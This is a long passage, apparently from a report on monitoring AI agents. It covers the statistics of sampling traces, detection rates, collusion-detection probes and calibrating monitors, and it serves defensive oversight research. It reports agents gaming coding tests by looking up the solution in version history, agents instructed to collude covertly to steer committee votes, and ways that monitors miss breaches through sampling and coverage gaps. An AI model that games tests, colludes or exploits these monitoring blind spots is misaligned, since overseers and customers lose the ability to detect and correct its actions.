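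This arrangement still leaves out the people affected by an agent's decisions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that even a complete trace may be inaccessible to them and may contain more personal data than a dispute requires. It distinguishes a trace from "accountability evidence", which connects an action to the policy behind it, the person responsible and a procedure that can change the outcome. The retailer's 95 percent coverage doesn't help a customer whom the agent wrongly denied a refund unless she can obtain the record of that decision and someone has the authority to reverse it.

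## How does sampling change what is detected?

A language model can read the retailer's 10,000 monthly refund traces for about $65, but having people review them all would cost $50,000 at the staff costs used earlier. Operators therefore often examine only a sample of the records that reach the monitor. A small sample is enough to estimate how often a common breach occurs, but it can easily miss a rare one and can leave out most of the evidence that several agents worked together.

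### The chance of catching at least one breach

Suppose a monitor keeps each record with probability q, independently of the others, and recognises every breach in the records it keeps. It misses any one breach with probability 1 − q and misses all of k breaches with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

| Breaches (k) | 0.1% sample | 1% sample | 10% sample |
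|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 65% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |

If a monitor samples at rate q, there must be about 3/q breaches for it to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. That means 30 breaches at a 10 percent sampling rate, 300 at 1 percent and 3,000 at 0.1 percent. A monitor with a 1 percent sample would probably discover a fault that affects hundreds of refunds, but it would have about a 90 percent chance of missing one that affects ten.

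The formula also assumes that the monitor samples each breach separately. If it samples whole traces at a rate of 1 percent and all 100 breaches occur in just five traces, the chance of catching any breach falls from 63 to 4.9 percent. However, an investigator who does catch one of those traces sees about 20 breaches in context.

### What a clean sample rules out

Finding no breaches in a random sample puts an upper limit on the breach rate but does not show that the rate is zero. If the true breach rate is p, a random sample of n records contains no breach with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 3,000 clean records, an operator can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 0.1 percent. In a system that produces 10 million outputs, a rate of 0.1 percent would mean 10,000 breaches. To bring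 the limit down to 100 breaches, the operator would have to examine 300,000 records and find no breaches.

If a sample contains no violations, the upper limit on the violation rate depends on the number of records examined and hardly at all on their share of all outputs. Such a sample of 3,000 gives a limit of 0.1 percent whether it comes from 100,000 outputs (a 3 percent sample) or 10 million (a 0.03 percent sample).

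The rule of three applies only to random samples. If staff pick 3,000 traces because customers complained and find no breaches, they cannot infer an upper limit on the breach rate in the other traces. The records must also be independent. If 3,000 messages come from 30 sessions, and an agent either commits breaches throughout a session or not at all, the effective sample size is 30 and the limit is about 10 percent. With 3,000 independent records, the limit rises from 0.1 to 0.11 percent if the reviewer recognises only 90 percent of breaches.

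### Pairs and groups

Detecting coordination usually requires at least two related records, and sampling can keep one and drop the other. Suppose two agents have 100 exchanges, each a message and a reply in its own conversation. If the monitor samples every message independently at rate q, it keeps both halves of an exchange with probability q². At a rate of 1 percent, that probability is one in 10,000, so the chance of keeping at least one complete exchange out of 100 is about 1 percent. If the monitor instead samples whole conversations at the same rate, the chance is 63 percent for the same amount of storage. Independent sampling would need a rate of 10 percent to match that chance.

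To keep whole conversations, the monitor can hash each conversation's identifier and keep the conversation if the result falls in the lowest 1 percent of possible values. Two companies that use the same hash function will keep the same conversations without consulting each other, but only if both record the same identifier, which they often don't.

Sometimes a monitor samples agents instead of records and keeps every record from the agents it chooses. If it chooses each agent with probability 20 percent, it will include all five members of a group only 0.03 percent of the time (0.2⁵). It will include at least two of them 26 percent of the time, which may be enough to raise suspicion but won't show how large the group is. It will include none of them 33 percent of the time.

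The choice of sampling unit also affects statistics about pairs of agents. In the earlier timing example, two agents that were each active for 60 minutes a day were active together for 12 minutes, compared with the 2.5 expected by chance. The table shows how much of that evidence remains when a monitor discards 90 percent of the data in different ways.

| What the monitor keeps | Shared minutes it records per day | Expected by chance |
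|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12 | 2.5 |
| 10% of each agent's active minutes, chosen separately | 0.12 | 0.025 |
| The same 10% of the day's minutes for all agents | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| Everything from 10% of agents | 12, but for only 1% of pairs | 2.5 |

The ratio of observed to expected is 4.8 in every row, but an analyst can't judge a pair from 0.12 of a shared minute. If minutes are chosen separately for each agent, collecting as much evidence as one full day provides would take about 100 days, compared with ten if all agents are sampled in the same minutes. Sampling agents suits an operator that wants to know whether coordination is common, but it will probably leave out any particular pair the operator is looking for.

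### When coverage gaps add to sampling

Sampling is only one of the points at which a breach can escape. With 80 percent coverage, 10 percent sampling, 90 percent sensitivity and reviewers who confirm 90 percent of the breaches that the monitor flags, the chance of catching any one breach is

0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 6.5 percent

If 50 breaches occur and the gaps fall at random, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9352⁵⁰, or 96.5 percent.

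But coverage gaps are rarely random. The retailer, for example, would miss every breach by its stock agent, which runs on the unlogged platform. If a campaign of 50 breaches has an 80 percent chance of falling entirely inside the coverage and otherwise falls entirely outside it, the chance of catching at least one breach is 0.8 × (1 − 0.919⁵⁰), or 79 percent.

| | Gaps fall at random | Whole campaign inside or outside coverage |
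|---|---|---|
| 50 breaches | 96.5% | 79% |
| 500 breaches | over 99.9% | 80% |
| 50 breaches, with sampling raised to 100% | over 99.9% | 80% |
| 50 breaches, with coverage raised to 95% | 98% | 94% |

The values in the right-hand column cannot exceed the coverage figure, however many breaches occur or records are sampled. An operator with a systematic gap in coverage should therefore pay to close it before paying to examine more of the records it already has.

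A monitor can also miss violations in the traces it examines. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, describe agents that passed a coding test by looking up the official solution in the project's version history. When the researchers showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, the model called it "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after they gave it a report of the issue. A monitor that relied on the model's first judgement could have missed every case even if it had examined every trace.

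### Ways to choose the sample

Operators can choose a sample in six main ways.

| Design | How the monitor chooses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Every trace has the same chance | Few examples of rare breaches |
| Head-based | Decides when a trace starts, then keeps all or none of it | Ignores whatever happens later |
| Tail-based | Decides after a trace ends, for example by keeping all traces with errors | Must hold every trace until it ends |
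| Stratified | Takes a set number from each group, such as each type of task | Helps only if the groups are well chosen |
| Risk-weighted | Gives traces with higher risk scores a higher chance | New kinds of breach may get low scores |
| Adaptive | Samples more after an alarm | The start of an incident may be lost |

*Sampling Strategies*, documentation from the monitoring software vendor Sentry, explains that head-based sampling keeps or drops entire traces, so the main risk is losing every model call and tool call in a dropped trace. Sentry advises customers to keep 100 percent of agent runs because model calls cost far more than recording them. Sentry gains when customers send it more data, but its argument is consistent with the retailer's experience, in which storage was the cheapest part of monitoring.

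Keeping every agent run can be awkward when agents run inside web requests, because the software makes its sampling decision when the request arrives, before the agent has started. Developers therefore have to list the web addresses that lead to agents. In Sentry's sample code, requests to any other address are normally sampled at 20 percent, so a developer who adds an agent at a new address and forgets to list it would lose four-fifths of its traces. For customers who cannot keep every trace, Sentry recommends recording metrics and logs for every model call, even when the trace is not kept.

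The blog post *Sampling Bias in Agent Traces* (tianpan.co, 2026) argues for tail-based sampling because an agent's failure may appear only on step 27 of a 30-step plan. It describes the problem with head-based sampling as bias and argues that a higher rate only adds more of the same, which is not quite right. A head-based sample at a uniform rate is unbiased because it keeps the same share of failures as of successes. A higher rate does capture more failures, but the main difficulty is that it does so slowly and at a high cost.

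A tail-based sample, by contrast, is biased on purpose. Suppose 200 of the retailer's 10,000 refund tasks contain a failed tool call, and 30 of the month's 100 breaches are among them. The monitor keeps all 200 and a random 1 percent of the other 9,800. On average, its 298 traces will include about 31 breaches, roughly ten times as many as a random sample of the same size. But a manager who divided 31 by 298 would conclude that about 10 percent of tasks break the rule, when the true figure is 1 percent. The sample also leaves out nearly all of the 70 breaches in tasks without a failed tool call.

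Stratified sampling guarantees that small groups appear in the sample. *Harness-Bench* (2026), a test of AI models combined with different agent software, used this method to select runs for close reading. For most of its sample, it took 80 runs from each combination of model and software, 20 with full marks and 60 without. It also recorded each run's probability of selection, which is needed to estimate how common an error was among all runs.

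Risk-weighted selection can help reviewers catch more errors with the same amount of review. *EviSearch* (2026), a system that uses AI agents to extract data from clinical trial reports, sends entries to a review queue based on disagreement between its agents. Reviewing the 15.6 percent of entries in this queue raised accuracy from 91.70 to 95.22 percent, while reviewing the same number at random raised it to 93.00 percent. The targeted review corrected 2.7 times as many errors, but more than half of the errors remained because they were in entries outside the queue.

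Adaptive sampling works well against long campaigns. Suppose an agent commits ten breaches a day for 30 days, and the monitor samples 1 percent of records until it finds a breach, then examines every later record. It will catch about 206 of the 300 breaches on average, compared with three at a constant 1 percent. If the campaign ends after three days and 30 breaches, it will catch only about four. An operator that stores every record but reads only a sample can recover the missed breaches by going back through the earlier records after an alarm.

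### Weighting an unequal sample

An analyst can correct for unequal sampling with inverse-probability weighting, which counts each record as 1 divided by its probability of selection. In the tail-based example, a trace with an error was certain to be kept, so it counts once. Any other trace had a 1 percent chance of being kept, so it counts as 100, representing itself and 99 that the monitor discarded. Over many months, this method gives the right answer on average.

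The estimate for a single month can be far from the true number of 100 breaches. On average, the sample contains 0.7 breaches from the traces without errors. About half the time it contains none, and the estimate is 30. If it contains one, the estimate is 130. Weighting also cannot correct for gaps in coverage, because a record that the monitor could never have selected, such as one from the outside platform, has no weight.

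The image-sharing company Pinterest uses this method in content moderation. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it estimates prevalence, the share of all views in a day that went to posts that violate a given policy. Each post has a number of views C and a risk score s from an existing safety model. Pinterest draws posts with a probability proportional to

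Cᵛ × (sᵍ + ε)

where v and g control how strongly views and risk affect the selection. The small constant ε ensures that every post has some chance. In production, both v and g are 1. A language model then decides whether each selected post violates the policy. The estimate divides the weighted views of violating posts by the weighted views of all selected posts. With v at 1, the views cancel out, and each post simply counts as 1 / (s + ε).

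In this invented example, ε is small enough to ignore. Of a million views, 980,000 go to posts with a score of 0.02 and 20,000 to posts with a score of 0.98. Views multiplied by score is 19,600 for both groups, so a sample of 1,000 will contain about 500 posts from each.

| | Low-risk posts | High-risk posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the sample | 500 | 500 |
| Violations found | 1 | 100 |
| Weight of each post (1 / s) | 50 | 1.02 |
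| Weighted violations | 50 | 102 |
| Weighted total | 25,000 | 510 |

The estimated prevalence is 152 / 25,510, or 0.6 percent, even though 10 percent of the sampled posts are violations. If Pinterest had sampled by views alone, it would have found about six violations instead of 101. But the only violation among the low-risk posts accounts for a third of the estimate, which would have been 0.4 percent if the sample had missed it. Pinterest's system flags days when a few heavily weighted posts dominate the result.

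Over a year of daily use, risk scores raised the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6.0 to 11.4, depending on the policy. Outsiders can't check these ratios because Pinterest keeps the underlying rates confidential. In a published simulation, raising g from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval 46 percent narrower. Raising g to 4 made the interval almost three times as wide as at 1, because a few low-risk posts then had very large weights.

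Dobi and colleagues also simulated a risk model that gets worse over time. When they severely weakened the scores, the average estimate moved by less than 0.3 percent, but the interval became 63 percent wider. A poor risk score therefore wastes part of the budget without distorting the average, as long as the analyst knows the sampling probabilities.

Weighting doesn't correct wrong labels. If the language model detects a share r of true violations and wrongly flags a share f of innocent posts, the measured prevalence is

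rθ + f(1 − θ)

where θ is the true prevalence. If θ is 0.1 percent, r is 90 percent and f is only 0.1 percent, the result is 0.19 percent, nearly twice the truth. When Pinterest's figures rise enough to trigger an alert, the company relabels the same posts and sends the most influential ones to human experts before it accepts that the rise is real.

An operator of AI agents could apply the method to traces, using the amount of money or the number of customers at stake in place of views. One sample would also give separate estimates for each model version or type of task. The method would still require a lot of labelling. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 posts a day per policy to detect weekly changes of 5 to 6.5 percent. The method also produces a rate rather than a list of offenders, and Pinterest doesn't use the labels to take action against posts.

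### Experiments on network traffic

Network engineers faced the same choices two decades ago, when traffic on the internet's main links became too heavy to record in full. In *Is Sampled Data Sufficient for Anomaly Detection?*, Mai, Chuah and colleagues (2006) measured how much a detector misses when traffic is sampled. A standard detector had found 21 sudden changes in volume in 17 hours of traffic from a large internet provider. They sampled that traffic in four ways and ran the detector again.

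Network traffic consists of packets, and the packets of one connection form a flow. A packet is roughly comparable to an event in an AI agent's records, and a flow to a trace. Mai and colleagues adjusted the four methods so that each produced about the same number of flows.

| Sampling method | Changes found at 1 packet in 10 (37% of flows) | 1 in 100 (8% of flows) | 1 in 1,000 (1.5% of flows) |
|---|---|---|---|
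| Random packets | 19 | 6 | 1 |
| Random whole flows | 21 | 18 | 13 |
| "Smart sampling", which favours large flows | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| "Sample-and-hold", which also favours large flows | 18 | 2 | 1 |

Random sampling of whole flows did best at every rate, but it kept more data. On a second recording, at the middle setting, it kept 7 percent of packets, while random packet sampling kept 1 percent. Smart sampling kept 63 percent of packets on that recording, so a lack of data doesn't explain its poor result. Most of the changes came from a burst of small flows, which smart sampling tends to discard. Operators who keep only the longest or most expensive agent traces could miss short breaches for the same reason.

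Mai and colleagues compared each result with what the detector found in the full traffic and did not investigate what caused the 21 changes. The table therefore measures how much sampling affects what the detector finds, not how many attacks each method would catch.

Part of the loss comes from noise that sampling adds. When one flow in 1,000 was sampled, this noise made up almost 80 percent of the variation in the number of flows. Sampling would also add noise to the retailer's count of sessions with a retry after a denial. In the full data, a rise from 20 to 25 a day is slightly larger than the normal daily variation of 4.4. In a 10 percent sample, it becomes a rise from 2 to 2.5 with a daily variation of about 1.4, so the monitor needs roughly ten times as many days to gather the same evidence.

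Sampling can also create false alarms. Mai and colleagues tested a program that detects port scans, in which a computer tries many addresses or services to see which respond. The program treats a connection with only one opening packet as a failed attempt, and many failures suggest a scan. Random packet sampling often leaves just one packet of a normal connection, which then looks like a failure. When one packet in 10 was sampled, false alarms tripled, while the program still detected about 80 percent of true scanners. At one in 500, it detected 46 percent. Sampling by flow did not cause the rise in false alarms.

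An AI monitor that samples single events would report false violations of path rules, such as a rule that every payment needs an approval. If it keeps 10 percent of events at random, it will have the matching approval for only one in ten of the payments it keeps. The other nine will look unapproved even if staff approved every one. To check path rules, the monitor therefore needs to keep whole traces. According to *TrajectoryDB* (2026), OpenAI has moved in this direction with long-running agents by monitoring the whole sequence of actions as it develops instead of each action separately.

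Other network studies show that the harm from sampling depends on what a detector measures. In 2006, a team led by Daniela Brauckhoff studied traffic that contained the Blaster worm. According to *Evaluating the Impact of Traffic Sampling on AATAC's DDoS Detection*, the team's detection remained good at every sampling rate when they used entropy, a measure of how evenly traffic is spread, for example across addresses. Packet sampling did more harm to detectors that relied on flows. A random sample can preserve the shape of a distribution reasonably well even when the counts become small, which is encouraging for statistics such as the mix of tools an AI agent uses.

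Detectors that look for particular content do worse. *Characterizing and Improving Distributed Intrusion Detection Systems* reports that the performance of Snort, a program that searches traffic for signs of known attacks, dropped considerably even when it received one packet in five. Progress' *Limitations of Flowmon ADS with packet level sampling* (2026) warns customers that some of the product's detection methods may produce more false alarms and miss more on sampled traffic. It lists a port scan method among those resistant to sampling, so the errors that Mai and colleagues found don't apply to every scan detector.

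### Experiments on agent traces

Nobody seems to have applied Mai and colleagues' experiment to AI agents by sampling a fixed set of traces at several rates and counting the breaches that remain in each sample. The closest work compares ways of choosing what a person should read.

Zhong and colleagues assume that misbehaviour is often more common in one group of agents than in another. The groups might be different models on the same test. In their tool, Hodoscope, a language model summarises each action in a few words, leaving out details of the particular task. Hodoscope places similar summaries close together on a map and directs the reviewer to areas where one group has many more actions than the others. The table gives the average position of the first confirmed misbehaviour in the review order.

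| Test | Hodoscope | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 (rewriting deleted code) | 1st action | 6th |
| ImpossibleBench (tasks that agents can pass only by cheating) | 4th | 91st |
| SWE-bench (fixing software faults) | 3rd | 29th |

The figure of 91 for random order is what we would expect, since about 1.1 percent of actions in that test were misbehaviour and a reviewer would need to read about 1 / 0.011 = 91 actions, on average, to find one. On Commit0, the tool revealed a previously unreported flaw that let agents recover the deleted code from the project's history. After the organisers fixed it, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0 to 18.8 percent.

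The savings in these results are in human reading, not computation, because a language model had to summarise every action before the reviewer began. The method also needs a suitable comparison group. If all the retailer's agents break a rule equally often, no area of the map will stand out. Zhong and colleagues add that misbehaviour in only one or a few runs may not form a visible cluster. The tool is therefore least useful for the very rare breaches that random sampling also misses. It may be more useful after a model update, when the old version can serve as the comparison group.

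A cheaper approach selects traces without a model. Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026), in *Signals*, look for simple signs of trouble or success, such as repeated or failed tool calls, or a user rephrasing a request or saying thank you. They used three methods to draw 100 traces each from a benchmark of airline and retail customer service. Three annotators, who did not know which method had selected each trace, judged whether it could help a developer improve the agent.

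| Method | Useful traces | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 44–64% |
| At least ten messages from the user | 74% | 64–82% |
| Signals | 82% | 73–89% |

Both targeted methods clearly beat random selection. The difference between them could be due to chance, so an operator might get most of the benefit by reading long conversations. The annotators agreed only moderately on what counted as useful, and the customers were simulated by language models. "Useful" is also a much looser standard than "contains a breach". An agent could politely and efficiently send a customer's address to the wrong person, and the trace might show none of these signs of trouble.

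### Examining everything cheaply or a sample well

An operator with a fixed budget can run a cheap check on every trace or a careful one on a few. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) argues for checking widely. Operators may have to re-evaluate thousands of traces whenever they change a prompt or model, and methods that make many model calls per trace are too slow and expensive for this. The paper's tool, LiteTrajEval, evaluates each trace in one call with a fixed budget. Its developers don't intend it to replace rule checks or human review.

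The choice between a simple check and a careful review of a sample depends on whether the simple check can detect the breach at all. Suppose the simple check flags half of the breaches of any type it was designed for and none of any other type. The careful review covers a random 10 percent of traces and recognises 95 percent of the breaches in them, whatever their type. The table shows the chance that each method finds at least one breach.

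| Breaches | Cheap check, known type | Cheap check, unknown type | Careful review of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 97% | 0% | 39% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 0% | 99% |

The quick check is much better at finding known types of breach, especially when breaches are rare, but it is useless for unknown types. The careful review will almost certainly find an unknown type of breach that happens 50 times, but neither method is likely to find one that happens only once.

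A script can check an exact rule, such as the retailer's $50 limit, in every case, so sampling makes no sense there. Sampling is more useful for judgements that need a person or an expensive model, such as whether a reply misled a customer. Even when a check is inexpensive, running it on everything produces more false alarms than running it on a sample, and somebody has to review them.

Random and targeted sampling work best together. hamel.dev's *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* lists what each targeted method misses. For example, a classifier tends to find the kinds of problems it can already detect, and customer feedback misses whatever customers don't report. The guide recommends including some random traces in every batch. At ten minutes each, reviewing 300 random traces a month would cost the retailer $1,500 in staff time. If 1 percent of traces contained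 a type of breach nobody had thought of, the batch would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one example.

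## How can anyone tell whether a monitor works?

In the examples so far, the operator knew the monitor's sensitivity and false-positive rate. In practice, someone has to measure both. This is hardest for rare breaches, because there are few real breaches to test the monitor on and many innocent cases that can trigger it.

### Nine real alarms in a thousand

Suppose a large company's AI agents run 1 million sessions, of which 10 contain a breach. The monitor has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. It flags 9 of the 10 breaches and about 1,000 of the 999,990 sessions without a breach, so only 9 of its roughly 1,009 alarms are real. The table shows how the same monitor performs when breaches are more common.

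| Breaches per million sessions | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

A precision of 0.9 percent can still be acceptable. At the staff rates used earlier, reviewing all 1,009 alarms costs about $5,000, or $560 for each breach found, which is cheap if a breach exposes thousands of customers' records. But reviewers who see 111 false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss alarms without reading them properly.

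Better sensitivity would hardly help, since a monitor that caught every breach would find only one more. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about nine in a million. The table also shows why precision on a test set means little by itself. Developers often use test sets in which a third or half of the cases are breaches, and almost any monitor looks precise on those.

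### What AUROC hides

Researchers often summarise a detector with its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen breach scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on where the operator sets the alarm threshold or on how common breaches are. But an operator has to choose a threshold, and only the highest-scoring innocent cases, those above it, cause false alarms.

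Suppose monitor A scores 80 percent of breaches above every innocent session and cannot distinguish the other 20 percent from innocent sessions. Its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. Monitor B scores every breach above 90 percent of innocent sessions but below the remaining 10 percent, so its AUROC is also 0.90. If the operator allows 1 percent false positives, monitor A catches about 80 percent of breaches and monitor B catches none. In the million-session example, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 innocent sessions before they reached monitor B's first breach.

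Sensitivity at a fixed false-positive rate is therefore the better figure to report, but measuring it takes many innocent cases. By the rule of three, an operator needs about 3,000 innocent cases without a false alarm to show that the false-positive rate is below 0.1 percent. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) found in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that NARCBench, an existing test of collusion detectors, has at most 36 innocent episodes in the section that tests detectors on unfamiliar situations. A detector with no false alarms in 36 episodes could still have a true false-positive rate of 8 percent. The best detectors there had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.85 but caught only 17 to 23 percent of collusion at a nominal 1 percent false-positive rate.

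### Agents that were told to collude and refused

Mohsin and Rahman built their own benchmark to find out what such detectors respond to. In its main task, a committee of three to eight AI agents discusses a case in public for four rounds and then votes between two options, one of which the evidence supports. In some episodes, certain agents receive a private instruction to steer the committee toward the other option, the target, without anyone noticing. Two or more such agents also get a private channel. In a second task, a board of agents decides whether to accept a change to a program that contains a hidden flaw.

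The paper reports a benchmark of 2,500 committee episodes and 1,476 code-review episodes, but its table of committee episodes adds up to 4,300. The main results compare 1,000 attempts at collusion, 412 of them successful, with 1,900 innocent episodes.

In earlier tests, every agent instructed to collude counted as a colluder, and no honest agent received that instruction. A detector could therefore get a perfect score by recognising the instruction, whatever the agent did next. The newer test adds a group of agents that receive the same instruction along with a note that they have decided not to follow it, and these agents then refuse in the private channel.

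Most of these detectors are probes, which score a model's activations as it writes. Mohsin and Rahman found three flaws in the usual way of testing them.

The first mistake is scoring an episode after the vote. A successful colluder votes for the target by definition, so the votes reveal who colluded. A rule that only checks whether anyone voted for the target had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote and caught nothing before it. For language models that read the public discussion, the AUROC was 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. The same mistake is easy to make with the refund agent. A monitor meant to hold improper payments must pass its test on the records that exist before the payment, not on the finished trace.

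The second flaw is that the probes mostly detect the instruction. A probe built by the published NARCBench method could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). A reconstruction of another published detector, AcMAS, flagged 88 percent of colluders and 85 percent of refusers. The best probe in the study was trained on both groups and separated them perfectly (AUROC 1.00). But when the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the model's input text, its AUROC fell to 0.61.

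The probe might have done badly on that last test only because its training data included no texts shortened in this way. The drop was also smaller in three repetitions, on the code-review task and on two other models, where the AUROC stayed between 0.746 and 0.797. Still, other evidence supports the same conclusion. The probe flagged 59 percent of the episodes in which agents received the instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted for the target. In live use, its alarm typically sounded in the same round the instruction arrived, before the agents had done much.

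The third flaw affects comparisons between probes and monitors that read text. In 57 percent of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote, so the public discussion contained little evidence of collusion. Mohsin and Rahman labelled the position each public message argued for and trained a classifier on those labels. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, the classifier caught 5 percent of attempts and the best probe caught 86 percent. The probe did better largely because it had access to the private instruction, not because it classified the same information more accurately.

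The paper describes the 5 percent as a ceiling on what a reader of the public record can catch, but in its own results, one of the language models that read the same discussions caught 25 percent of attempts, and a simple word-count classifier caught 20 percent. The ceiling applies only to monitors that track which option each agent supports, and wording and tone evidently carry some further information. The silent attempts also tended to be harmless, since about 86 percent failed.

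A detector that responds to instructions can still be useful. If a stranger hides a command in a customer's message, the retailer would want to know that its refund agent received it, whether or not the agent obeyed. But the monitor should report it as a suspicious instruction rather than a breach, because the agent may have refused to follow it.

### What the probes could still detect

To look for the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman instructed another set of agents to collude but told them the choice was theirs. Of these, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. Because both groups had received the instruction, a probe trained to tell them apart could not rely on it. After the researchers removed the instruction, this probe separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the other probe. It was much weaker as an alarm. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, its best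 version caught 45 percent of attempts, and more training examples did not help.

In a further test, the researchers trained the goal of colluding into some agents' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and gave no agent an instruction to collude. The agents trained to collude voted for the target in 96 percent of cases. The instruction-based probe distinguished them from honestly trained agents with an AUROC of 0.995, so probes don't respond only to text in a prompt.

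Here too, the near-perfect AUROC is a poor guide to how well the probe works as an alarm. At the threshold from the main benchmark, the probe flagged every episode with a trained-in goal, but also 21 percent of episodes in which the agents had honest training and 28 percent of those with the unmodified model. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught 14 percent of the episodes with a trained-in goal. The test covered only ten scenarios, and the probe may have responded to traces of the training examples instead of a goal.

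Neither result shows that probes can find collusion that agents develop by themselves. When Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to another team's recordings of spontaneous collusion, it did no better than chance. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.89, because those agents discussed their collusion openly, as the agents on the German wiki did.

Probes also need every agent's activations. A retailer that rents its model, an outside auditor with a set of logs, and a city comparing contractors' bids usually don't have these, so the relevant results for them are those on text.

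### Setting the threshold

The standard way to set an alarm threshold is conformal calibration, which uses a set of innocent episodes, as Ghanem's detector does. With m innocent episodes and a target false-positive rate α, the operator sorts their scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at position

⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. With 999 episodes and a target of 1 percent, that is the 990th score. If a new innocent episode comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Only the last ten places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent.

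The guarantee needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but it holds only on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With a particular set of 999 episodes, the true rate will usually be between about 0.5 and 1.7 percent. The guarantee also doesn't cover sensitivity, so a monitor that assigned random scores could meet it.

The guarantee fails when new traffic differs from the calibration set. In the committee task, the usual calibration exceeded its guaranteed false-alarm rate on instructions with new wording, because honest agents that had received a private instruction scored higher than expected. Calibrating on wording that was not in the probe's training data fixed this. When Mohsin and Rahman moved the monitor between the committee and code-review tasks, the AUROC stayed above 0.96, but the threshold set for 1 percent false alarms produced 2.5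 percent in one direction and 4.0 percent in the other. If the false-alarm rate rose fourfold in the million-session example, there would be 4,000 false alarms instead of 1,000.

An operator should therefore recalibrate after any change to the model, the prompts or the mix of tasks, just as it would draw a new baseline. Calibration requires no examples of breaches, but it requires innocent episodes, and ordinary traffic may contain breaches that nobody has noticed. If 20 of the 999 calibration episodes are undetected breaches and score higher than all the others, the threshold at the 990th score falls in the middle of the breaches, and the monitor will miss about half of similar ones. Somebody should read the highest-scoring calibration episodes before accepting the threshold.

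### Choosing the innocent cases

A monitor's false-positive rate is measured on the innocent cases in its test and may not hold for others. The first version of Mohsin and Rahman's benchmark compared colluding groups only with ordinary honest ones, and a probe separated the two perfectly (AUROC 1.00). But the probe scored failed attempts at collusion as highly as successful ones, and it flagged lone "colluders" that had no partner. Mohsin and Rahman then added innocent groups that each resembled colluders in one respect. The right-hand column of the table gives an equivalent of each group for the retailer.

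| Innocent group in the committee task | Equivalent for the refund agents |
|---|---|
| Agents that coordinate in private for an honest reason | Two agents divide a queue of complaints |
| Agents that receive the instruction and refuse | An agent turns down a customer's attempt to trick it |
| Agents that openly prefer the target | An agent recommends a refund and gives its reasons |
| Groups under open pressure to choose the target | A product recall leads every agent to grant more refunds |
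| Ordinary groups | Routine complaints |

Honest coordination is the most important case to include in a test, because it is common and easy to mistake for collusion. The reconstructed AcMAS detector flagged 76 percent of the honest coordinators, compared with 19 percent of agents in ordinary groups. Honest coordinators were also the main source of false alarms for the probe trained on free choices, which seems to detect private agreement more than secret intent.

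A monitor's false alarm rate also depends on the mix of innocent cases. About a third of the innocent episodes in the committee task involve honest coordination. Suppose a monitor flags 3 percent of these and 0.1 percent of the other innocent episodes, for an overall rate of about 1 percent. At a company whose agents honestly coordinate in 90 percent of their innocent sessions, the overall rate would be about 2.7 percent. Developers should publish the rate for each type of innocent case so that operators can calculate the overall rate for their own traffic.

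Labels can also be wrong. An automatic check, whose results nobody verified by reading the episodes, suggested that in 24 percent of the refusers' episodes at least one agent had sided with the target after all, mostly in private messages.

### Planting test cases in live traffic

A benchmark can't show how a monitor performs on an operator's own agents, and real breaches may be too rare to test it on. Random checks don't solve this. In the million-session example, about 999,000 sessions raise no alarm, and one of them contains a breach. A reviewer who read 3,000 of those sessions at random would have a 0.3 percent chance of finding it.

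The operator can instead plant breaches and count how many the monitor detects. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), researchers planted 100 errors in synthetic financial audit documents and found the results statistically indistinguishable from clean baselines. If they hadn't known about the errors, they could have concluded that nothing was wrong.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes such tests for AI developers that use agents in their own research. The developer would plant flaws throughout its agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and report the share that both the automated monitors and the human reviewers missed. US regulators already require similar tests in other fields. Airport security staff see images of fictitious weapons on their live X-ray screens, and medical laboratories must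 process samples whose results are known to the test's organisers but not to the laboratory. Pistillo and most of the other contributors work at Apollo Research, which has run tests of this kind on monitors from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Testing the whole process matters because a flag may never reach a person. Suppose the retailer plants 200 improper refunds. The monitor flags 180, an automatic filter passes 120 of those to staff, and staff recognise 90 as breaches. The monitor's sensitivity is 90 percent, but the whole process catches only 45 percent of the planted refunds. GovAI criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag planted attacks but not how many of those flags pass the later filters. It recommends that developers publish the share of planted attacks that reaches human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection.

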